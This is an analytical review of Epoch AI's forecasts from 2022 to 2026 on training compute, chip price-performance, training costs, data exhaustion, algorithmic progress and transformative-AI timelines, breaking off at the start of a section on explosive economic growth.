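# Epoch AI's forecasting record, 2022 to 2026

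## The first projections: compute, chips and training cost (2022–2023)

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that has tracked and forecast AI development since 2021. Its main asset is a public database of machine learning models, which held over 3,700 systems from 1950 onwards, according to its *AI scaling* (updated November 2026). Donors and clients fund the work. Its *2025 impact report* (2026) lists projects commissioned by AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

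For most of its forecasts, Epoch estimates some quantity for every model in the database, fits a growth rate, extends the trend, and then looks for anything that might change it, such as money or physical limits. Its researchers began with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication, and 1e26 FLOP means 10 to the power 26 of them. Developers often don't publish this number, so Epoch reconstructs many of its figures from the number of chips, the length of the training run and the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved.

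Epoch's early papers give growth as a doubling time and its later ones as a yearly multiple. If compute doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. Doubling every six months is 4x a year, and 5x a year means doubling about every 5.2 months. Over five years, 4x a year compounds to about 1,000x and 5x a year to about 3,100x.

### Training compute

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems dating from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months up to 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. After 2010, as deep learning spread, the doubling time fell to 5.7 months (uncertainty range 4.3 to 9.0 months), or growth of about 4.3x a year.

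Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a separate trend to 16 very large models, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015. These models used about 100 times as much compute as the rest, and their compute doubled only every 9.9 months, or 2.3x a year. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. They had picked the group by intuition and found a statistical rule for it afterwards, and they thought the slower growth might be noise.

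Their caution was justified. The trend line for large-scale models ended at about 8e23 FLOP at the start of 2022, and at 2.3x a year it would have reached only about 1e25 by the start of 2025. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above 1e26, at least ten times the projected level. Part of the error came from the data, because two AlphaGo versions from 2017 were placed so high on the early charts that later growth looked slow. In an earlier analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A more recent Epoch AI table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP and GPT-3 at 3.1e23, a ratio of nearly 500.

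Also in 2022, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla turned the historical trend into numbers for future years in *Projecting Compute Trends in Machine Learning*, which Epoch AI published. They reasoned that compute could not go on doubling every six months indefinitely, because spending on it would then outgrow the economy. At some date growth would have to fall back towards the pace of Moore's law, and that date depended on how fast computing got cheaper. They considered three cases:

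- If a tenfold fall in the cost of computation took 12 years, fast growth could last about 8 more years. They gave this case a weight of 75%.
- If it took 7 years, fast growth could last about 12 (20%).
- If it took 4 years, fast growth could last about 18 (5%).

They then simulated 10,000 paths, each with its own growth rates and slowdown date. The median projection for the largest training run was 7.9e25 FLOP in 2025, with a range of 2.1e25 to 1.4e26, and 4.7e28 FLOP in 2030, with a range of 5.1e26 to 3.0e29. They labelled these figures "projections, not predictions", meaning the results of naive extrapolation rather than their best guess with everything considered.

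The 2025 range held on 1 January, the natural reading of the projection's formula, when no model in Epoch's data had passed 1e26 FLOP. By the middle of the year, xAI had released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5e26 FLOP, more than three times the top of the range. Grok 4 is still about three times above the median projection if that projection is extended to July. The projection therefore had the right order of magnitude, but it was too low and its range was too narrow. The range for 2030, by contrast, is too wide. It spans a factor of nearly 600, and Grok 4 had almost reached the bottom of it by 2025, so an outcome inside it would be weak evidence of forecasting skill.

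### From 4x to 5x a year

In 2024 Sevilla and Roldán repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. They dropped the hand-picked large-scale group and defined a frontier model as one that ranks among the ten largest by training compute when it is released. Under this definition, frontier compute had grown 5.3x a year since 2010, but only about 4.2x a year after 2018. The 4.2x figure excludes the two problematic AlphaGo versions; including them lowers it to 3.3x. Training compute for language models had grown faster, at 9.5x a year from 2017, but mostly because they started small. After they caught up with the rest of the field in 2020, it grew about 5x a year. Epoch AI recommended 4–5x a year as the summary figure.

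Epoch's later figures are at the top of that range. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a 2025 analysis, gives growth of 4.8x a year since 2020. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, gives 5x a year, and elsewhere Epoch gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for that figure.

| Published | Models counted | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
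| 2022 | Milestone models, without the largest | 2010–2022 | 4.3x |
| 2022 | "Large-scale" models | 2015–2022 | 2.3x |
| 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x |
| 2024 | Ten largest at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2x |
| 2025 | Five largest language models | from 2020 | 4.8x |
| 2026 | Frontier language models | from 2020 | 5x |

Most of the difference between 4x and 5x comes from the second column. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still reported 4.4x for notable models of every kind since 2010. That is a small change from 2022 and gives little reason to think that growth sped up.

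Epoch AI also split the growth in training compute into its causes. It found that the increase in the number of chips per training cluster contributed most, at 40% to 48% depending on how many top models are included in the sample. Longer training runs account for about a third, but Epoch found a limit to this source of growth, since runs lasting much more than a year look unlikely. If runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

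Sevilla and Roldán tested the 4–5x rate against existing models. They started from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, and projected the trend forward to the two largest models known when they wrote, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. At 4x a year, the largest run would have reached 1e25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and 4e25 by December 2023, when Gemini Ultra did. At 5x a year, it would have reached 3e25 and 8e25. Epoch's estimates for the two models, 2e25 and 5e25, fall between the 4x and 5x projections.

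This is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were in the data used to estimate the growth rate, so the trend line was bound to pass near them. Epoch also knew the answer when it chose the starting model and the rates to try, unlike someone who publishes a forecast in advance. To its credit, Epoch reran the exercise using only models from before GPT-3, which gave growth rates of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extending those rates from GPT-3 to December 2023 gives a range of 2e25 to 3e26 FLOP. A careful forecaster in 2020 could have given that fifteenfold range, and it would have been right but not very informative.

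Sevilla and Roldán also recommended 4–5x a year as the baseline for future growth, which later allowed a fairer test. Starting from Gemini Ultra's 5e25 FLOP in December 2023, that rate gives between 4.5e26 and 6.4e26 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, at an estimated 5e26 FLOP, falls within that range. This is only one data point, and the estimate is Epoch's own, but Sevilla and Roldán recommended the rate before Grok 4 was released, so they could not have fitted it to the result.

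The 5x rate is well supported up to 2025, but since then it has rested more on earlier data than on new records. By mid-2026 the same baseline implies a run of roughly 2e27 to 3e27 FLOP, but Epoch's 2026 overview still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. There may be a larger undisclosed run, although Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP.

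### Chips

Developers can get more compute by spending more or by buying hardware with better price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar buys. In 2022 Epoch AI measured price-performance for 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, released from 2006 to 2021. It doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. The doubling time was shorter, at 2.07 years, for 26 GPUs common in machine learning research, and longer, at 2.95 years, for the best-value GPU of each month. The researchers suspected that the machine learning figure partly reflected laboratories choosing better chips rather than chips improving faster. They settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and called anything under 2 or over 3 implausible given the data.

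Epoch's current estimate lies outside that band. Epoch AI calculates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3. The two studies measure slightly different things. The 2022 study counted each GPU model once and measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 32 binary digits. The new estimate weights chips by how much buyers spent on them and includes their faster arithmetic on shorter numbers. It also prices Google's and Amazon's own chips near what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips' performance per dollar look better. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* had already begun to treat AI chips separately, keeping 47 accelerators apart from 1,948 general GPUs.

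The 1.7-year figure therefore shows that 2.5 years was a poor guide to what AI developers would get for their money, but not that the 2022 measurement was wrong. The recent rate depends on the dates chosen, because buyers' gains come in jumps. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Over a longer period, NVIDIA's GB300, on sale from 2025, costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of the company's P100 and delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. That is also a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years.

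Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts when GPUs will stop getting faster. It attributes almost all past gains in GPU speed to smaller transistors and more processing cores. The model assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core needs some minimum number of transistors (the lowest in the data was 600,000). Performance grows on trend until transistors stop shrinking, with a median date of 2030. Adding cores then brings further gains until about 2033, when performance levels off. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI expected progress to stop between 2027 and 2035, at 1e14 to 1e15 operations per second for a single GPU.

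The forecast cannot be proved wrong yet, because the period it covers begins in 2027. Evidence on the mechanism is mixed. Hennessy (2026) notes in Stanford lecture slides, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, that the time between generations of chip manufacturing is increasing, as one would expect if miniaturisation were getting harder. But improvement in chip performance has not slowed to match. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the doubling time of these GPUs' performance at 1.44 years for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.69 years for 32-bit.

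The ceiling applies to 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out tensor cores, the specialised units that multiply matrices, as well as chips built in stacked layers. Much AI training already used lower-precision numbers in 2022. General GPU performance could therefore flatten as forecast while AI hardware kept improving. The forecast also gives its limit as 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar, but that is what a whole GPU at the limit would compute in three years, before dividing by its price.

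### Training cost

If compute grows 5x a year and price-performance about 1.5x, spending has to grow a little over 3x. Ben Cottier used the same kind of arithmetic in his first estimate for Epoch, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). He divided the training compute of each of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 by the amount of compute a dollar bought at the time, assuming that every chip ran at 35% of its peak speed and lasted two years. The estimate covered only the final training run, without staff or failed experiments. Cost had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.1x, across all the systems, but by only 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 1.6x, for large-scale ones.

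Cottier's best guess for the most expensive training run in 2025 was $380 million, after adjusting the trends for biases in the estimates and, partly on intuition, for signs of a coming slowdown. *70 Years of AI*, Malik's visualisation of Epoch's database, reports a peak training cost of $388 million through 2025. The guess was within about 2% of that figure, though some of this must be luck, since the 90% interval ran from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Simply extending either trend would have been less accurate. The most expensive run in the data was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million in 2022, and growth of 3.1x a year from there would have brought the record to about $100 million by mid-2025. The large-scale trend was further off, projecting $80 million at the start of 2030.

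Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) made the second estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They narrowed the sample to 41 models from late 2015 to 2023 that ranked in the top ten by compute at release. They also collected hardware prices instead of inferring cost from compute. To these they added servers, networking and electricity, and they charged each training run for the value its hardware lost during the run.

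The amortised cost of a training run is far smaller than the purchase price of the hardware. In Cottier and colleagues' model, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, because newer chips offer more for the money. A 100-day run therefore uses up about 9% of the hardware's value at the start of the run. They estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the amortised cost of the run, including energy, was $40 million. The amortised cost is the better guide to what a single model costs its developer, though the purchase price better indicates who can afford to enter the business.

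On this measure, costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. The earlier headline figure of 3.1x covered all notable systems. For the largest models, the estimate rose from 1.6x to 2.4x. The 2.4x figure is sensitive to the prices of Google's in-house chips, which Cottier and colleagues had to estimate from production costs. Without models that used those chips, growth is about 2.9x a year.

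They then extended the trend from GPT-4's $40 million and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to reach that level sooner and had spoken of runs in 2024 costing close to a billion dollars. With a few weeks left, the highest publicly known cost is well below both forecasts. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the most expensive run in Epoch's database in constant dollars and finds a roughly tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026. That puts the cost at about $400 million, compared with about $740 million on the 2.4x trend line. Unless a much more expensive model comes to light, the forecast will turn out too high by a factor of two or more.

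Epoch has raised its estimate of annual growth in training costs from 2.4x, which it still quoted in September 2025, to 3.5x, which its dashboard showed in November 2026. The new rate is consistent with 5x growth in compute and the recent gains in price-performance, but it is hard to reconcile with the rise in the record training cost since GPT-4. That rise was tenfold in a little over three years, or about 2x a year, whereas growth of 3.5x a year from $40 million would have produced a run costing around $2.6 billion by July 2026. The two rates can both be right if the trend line describes a group of models that was catching up with the leaders, or if the most expensive recent runs are missing from the database. Either way, 3.5x is not a safe rate for projecting the cost of the next record run.

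## Two estimates that moved: training data and algorithmic progress (2022–2025)

Besides chips and money, developers need text to train a model on and methods that turn compute into ability. Epoch has revised its estimates of both more than its estimate of how fast compute grows. It moved its projected date for good public text running out from 2024 to 2028, and roughly doubled its estimate of the yearly gain from better methods.

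### When the text runs out

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the stock of human-made data with the growing demand for it. They estimated that the stock grows slowly, by about 7% a year for text in general and 4–5% for high-quality text, because it depends on the number of internet users and the size of the economy. Demand, measured as the size of the largest training datasets, was doubling every 15.8 months (1.7x a year), and the text would run out when demand caught up with the stock.

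They projected demand both by extending past growth in dataset sizes and by working out how much text training runs could use, given Epoch's projections of training compute. According to scaling laws that DeepMind published in 2022, a model gets the most from its compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, about 0.8 English words on average, and a parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The best dataset size for a run with compute *C* is therefore √(20*C*/6) tokens, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text.

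Epoch's summary of the work, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gives these median dates for exhaustion, with 90% intervals:

| Data | If past dataset growth continues | If datasets follow compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

High-quality text meant books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, about 9 trillion words in all. The estimate for low-quality text ranged from 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words. Villalobos and colleagues called their assumptions unrealistic because they left out major improvements in how efficiently models use data. In a poll, Epoch staff gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

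*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024) replaced the high-quality estimate with an estimate of the usable stock of public text, which it put at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that developers would use all of that text between 2026 and 2032, with a median year of 2028.

Two findings had raised the estimate of the stock. Researchers had shown that models trained on carefully filtered web text could outperform those trained on curated collections of books and papers. There is far more web text, so this raised the estimate fivefold. Other researchers had found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these changes raise the old estimate from about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 trillion and 250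 trillion, close to the new central figure.

The 2022 forecast therefore underestimated the supply of text but was fairly accurate about demand. In spring 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. That was more than the 9 trillion words of high-quality text that Epoch had counted in 2022, and it happened within months of the forecast's median date for using them up.

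Raising the estimated stock thirtyfold postponed the projected date of exhaustion by only about four years, because demand grows exponentially. Epoch later measured dataset growth at 2.7x a year. From 15 trillion tokens in spring 2024, that rate gives about 40 trillion in 2025, 109 trillion in 2026 and 295 trillion in spring 2027, so the stock would last about three years. If the stock is 100 trillion tokens, it would run out a year earlier, and if it is 1,000 trillion, a little over a year later. Epoch's official median is later, in 2028, partly because half of the projection is based on compute growth. When compute grows 4x a year, the optimal dataset size only doubles each year, so reaching the same size takes a little over four years.

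Overtraining would use up the stock of text sooner. An overtrained model has fewer parameters and is trained on more text than is optimal for its compute budget, which makes it cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five means using five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, which takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would exhaust the stock in 2027, and that overtraining by a factor of 100 would do so in 2025. They thought either level of overtraining could maximise a developer's profits, depending on demand for the model. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was overtrained by a factor of ten.

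### Running out of text and running out of progress

Press coverage tended to assume that AI progress would end when the supply of training text ran out. O'Brien (2024), in *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*, quoted Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the forecast, warning of "a serious bottleneck". He also quoted Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, who was not involved in the study. Papernot doubted that developers needed ever larger models, but worried about training on AI-generated text, which he compared to photocopying a photocopy.

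Epoch's written position was milder. According to an earlier reply in the discussion of *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, the "soft consensus" at Epoch was that data would probably hold back scaling less than compute, though this rested more on intuition than on rigorous research. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that even with a fixed 300 trillion tokens, developers could keep enlarging their models and gain the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute before performance levelled off. They expected progress beyond 2030 to need new approaches, such as synthetic data (text that models generate), learning from images and video, or methods that learn more from each token. They expected those efforts to succeed because a data shortage would attract investment in them.

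By 2025 Epoch was treating the supply of public human text separately from the supply of data as a whole. *AI in 2030*, its study of whether scaling can continue to the end of the decade, said that training runs could use up that text before 2030 but that data as a whole would not run out. Epoch estimated that images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, if training on them improves valuable abilities as much as training on text does. As an example of synthetic data, it cited DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Epoch estimated that R1's reasoning training started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while practising on them.

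By December 2026, less than a year into the forecast window for exhaustion, the evidence suggests that the text had not yet run out. On trend, the largest dataset would now hold about 200 trillion tokens. Leading developers rarely publish dataset sizes, but training compute can be used to check this roughly. Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch's records at about 5e26 FLOP, would be trained most efficiently on about 40 trillion tokens. To use 300 trillion with the same compute, xAI would have had to overtrain it by a factor of more than 50. Unless much larger runs are undisclosed, 2028 now looks a little early for exhaustion, mainly because the compute used in the largest known run is no longer growing as fast as the forecast assumed.

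It is much clearer that models have kept improving since the original date for exhausting high-quality text passed two years ago. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that put it ahead of every other model, and its mathematics score was a new record. Much of the industry's effort has also gone where Epoch expected. In February 2026 Epoch's Anson Ho wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks on which models practise and are marked automatically. A shortage of text may have changed what developers buy.

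### How Epoch measures better methods

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If one model needs 1e24 FLOP to reach some score and a better-designed model needs only 5e23 a year later, methods have improved 2x. Developers rarely retrain old models to make this comparison, so researchers collect the date, compute and score of many published models and use statistics to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. This is difficult because methods have improved and compute has grown over the same period.

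Work on the question began with image recognition. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Epoch researchers published their own study of image recognition in 2022 and then turned to language. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well a model predicts the next word in two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, which means methods improved 2.8x a year. The familiar figure of "about 3x a year" is much less certain than it sounds, because the 90% interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months, equivalent to yearly improvements of 64x to 1.5x.

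The next estimate was twice as high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) had to compare models across many years, but most benchmarks are useful only briefly before models score near the top. It therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using a method Epoch also uses for the ECI. The method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model should score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, and its expected score follows an S-shaped curve as the gap between the two changes. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks.

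To get from ability to algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that

ability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* the quality of the methods, including the training data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

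This result depends heavily on *k*. The first two Llama families give 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no good reason to drop it. Across all three families, the estimates range from 1x to 50x.

### Why the estimate doubled

The rise from about 3x to 6x seems to come mostly from a change of method. The 2024 study measured next-word prediction, whereas the 2025 study used benchmarks of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores also reflect improvements that barely show up in next-word prediction, such as training a model to follow instructions or to reason before it answers. Nearly all of the 2025 range lies inside the 2024 range, so the new figure is at most a weak correction of the old one. Ho and colleagues described their estimates as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent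 with it.

Progress may also have sped up. In the same study, the ability of leading models grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards, with the change coming around the time developers were moving towards reasoning models. But the faster growth could have come from compute as well as from methods, and the 6x figure is an average, so it cannot show whether progress sped up. The detection method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time when the researchers tried it on simulated data that had none.

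### Does the gain depend on scale?

The 2024 estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. At small scale, the innovations they tested accounted for less than 10x in total.

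They traced most of the missing gain to methods that help more as training runs get larger. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, a type of neural network that reads text one step at a time. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, then replaced them. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM was 7.9x at one level of performance and 29x at a higher one. Undoing four later refinements to the Transformer made it somewhat less efficient but did little to change how performance improved with compute.

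Gundlach and colleagues then extended these results to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP. They attributed a gain of 352x to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7x to a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6x to all the other innovations they counted. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Epoch's total of 22,000x over eleven years is equivalent to 2.5x a year, so the annual rates are fairly close. The more serious disagreement is about the cause. Progress that looked like a steady flow of inventions may have come largely from two inventions whose benefits grew as developers used more compute.

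In an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Epoch's researchers tested this possibility by fitting versions of their model in which the benefit of scale could change over time. They found that the effect was negligible and left it out. But their data came from published models, in which newer methods and larger runs usually went together. Gundlach and colleagues could vary the two separately, so their evidence on this point is better.

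Their own experiments are seriously limited because the largest Transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, tiny by modern standards, and most of the 3,360x comes from extrapolating trends far beyond anything they tested. The total is also sensitive to the details. A conference abstract for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put it at 6,930x, about twice the later figure.

Ho, lead author on both Epoch studies, replied in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He accepted most of the criticism and wrote that almost all existing estimates, including his own, had been misleading. He also took seriously an objection from Parker Whitfill. If the laboratories with the best methods also use unusually large or small amounts of compute, some of the effect is statistically attributed to the wrong cause, and the true rate could be up to nine times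 slower than Ho's paper had estimated.

But Ho concluded that better data and scale-dependence both play an important part. He objected to an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude and pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent methods can. Ho's best guess, counting every stage of training, was 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he added that his estimate might change from day to day.

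Gundlach then tried another approach, in Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*|

One analysis used records from a public contest to train a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 as fast as possible. At that small, fixed scale, gains were 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2x with better data included. The contest records show that methods also improve without growth in scale, though more slowly than Epoch's headline figures imply.

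| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8x (1.5x–64x) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability across 38 benchmarks | 6x (1x–50x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Known innovations, extended to 2023 scale | 2.1x |
| Gundlach, 2026 | Small models of fixed size, same data | 1.6x |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training, including data | 10x (2x–50x) |

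Forecasters need to know whether the gains would continue if compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale-dependence as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation: researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If so, they might find more improvements for small runs once growth in compute slowed.

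### Epoch as the yardstick: the "biological anchors" review

Other forecasters have used Epoch's estimates to check earlier predictions. The best-known of these predictions is *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, partly by comparison with the brain, and when developers would have that much. She measured this in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. The forecast centred on the 2050s, and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson moved the median to 2043.

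In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander examined why those dates now looked too late. He relied on a report card by John Crox, who had compared the forecasts' inputs with Epoch's figures. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. By Epoch's figures, it grew about 10.7x a year, from 3.6x for compute and 3.0x for algorithms. Most of the error came from algorithms, which they had expected to improve only 1.3x a year. Cotra had started from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, assumed somewhat slower progress, and said she had done very little research on the question. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

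The review takes Epoch's figures as correct, so it shows how much forecasters trust Epoch but does not test Epoch's accuracy. Those figures are uncertain. Epoch's current rates of 5x for compute and 6x for algorithms would give combined growth of 30x a year instead of 10.7x, while 3.6x for compute and Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1x for algorithms would give about 7.6x. All three totals are well above the forecast's 3.6x, so Alexander's main conclusion, that the forecast underestimated growth, holds whichever is right. The 2030 date is less certain because it comes from multiplying compute by algorithms as if they grew independently. If much of the algorithmic gain appears only as training runs get larger, a slowdown in compute would slow both.

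## Timelines to advanced AI and economic growth (2023–2025)

In 2023 Epoch researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to use the behaviour of language models to estimate the compute needed for human-level AI, without the brain comparisons in *Biological Anchors*. Epoch researchers also studied how such AI would affect the economy, first in a review of the arguments and then in a model called GATE.

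### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human's, the model is at least as competent as the human. A model can also be competent without imitating people, as when a program plays excellent Go in a style no human would use. The compute needed to imitate people is therefore an upper limit on the compute needed to match their competence.

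Their method, the Direct Approach, starts from DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, which predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of human text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other terms are constants fitted to data. Human text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss of *E*. The gap *L* − *E* measures how far the model falls short of perfect imitation. It is also the average evidence per token available to an ideal judge deciding whether a human or the model wrote the text.

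To be 90% sure, a judge who starts at even odds must reach odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln 9 (about 2.2) units of evidence. An ideal judge therefore needs roughly 2.2/(*L* − *E*) tokens. People miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied this number by a "slowdown" factor. If the gap is 0.01 and the slowdown is 50, a human judge needs about 11,000 tokens, the length of two average scientific papers. Under DeepMind's law, reducing the gap to 0.01 takes about 6e32 FLOP, roughly a million times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

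Epoch AI used this limit to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Its test was whether AI could write convincing scientific papers. Because the method gives an upper limit, Epoch lowered the compute requirements, for example from 1e32 to 1e30 FLOP. It then simulated growth in spending, hardware and algorithmic progress many times and counted how often effective compute passed the requirement by each year. In the latest version, the median date is 2029, with a 57% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2084.

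Epoch warned that these results were not its authors' overall view of when transformative AI would arrive. Barnett and Besiroglu called their compute estimate "highly speculative" and said nobody had yet tested the method empirically. They were least sure how long a convincing text had to be. Epoch took both that length and the slowdown factor from polls of its own staff.

The forecast depends heavily on these two guesses. Under DeepMind's scaling law, ten times the compute makes the convincing text only about 40% longer, so a text ten times as long takes about three million times the compute. *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), by Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, tested how much changing the guesses moves the median date. Requiring text ten times as long delayed it from 2033, the default at the time, to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five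 times slower than ideal ones delayed it to 2076. The group thought the framework could be extremely valuable but doubted that the scaling law would hold for scientific text or for much larger models.

In his *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere called the approach elegant but objected to some of its assumptions. For example, a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally give itself away with an obvious mistake. He aptly described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper limit. Developers have since made much of their progress by training models on problems with checkable answers. That can make a model much better at mathematics without making its writing harder to tell from a person's, so imitation may be a poor guide to when AI becomes transformative.

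It is too early to test the predicted date, but the spending assumptions can be checked now. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Epoch's 2023 inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. Of these inputs, spending growth affected the result most.

| Source of inputs | Yearly growth in spending | Median date |
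|---|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults in mid-2023 | 34–91% | 2036 |
| Tournament experts | 6–20% | 2052 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 6–11% | 2065 |

The cost of the most expensive known training run has since grown by about 100% a year, so Epoch's range was too low but much closer than the others. But in October 2023, Epoch replaced the trend for the largest runs with the faster trend for all significant runs, which raised its range to 146–246%. The change made the forecast date earlier and the spending assumption less accurate.

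### Explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked what would happen to the economy if AI could do most human work. They defined explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 30%. That is about ten times the usual growth rate, and measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds after a crash.

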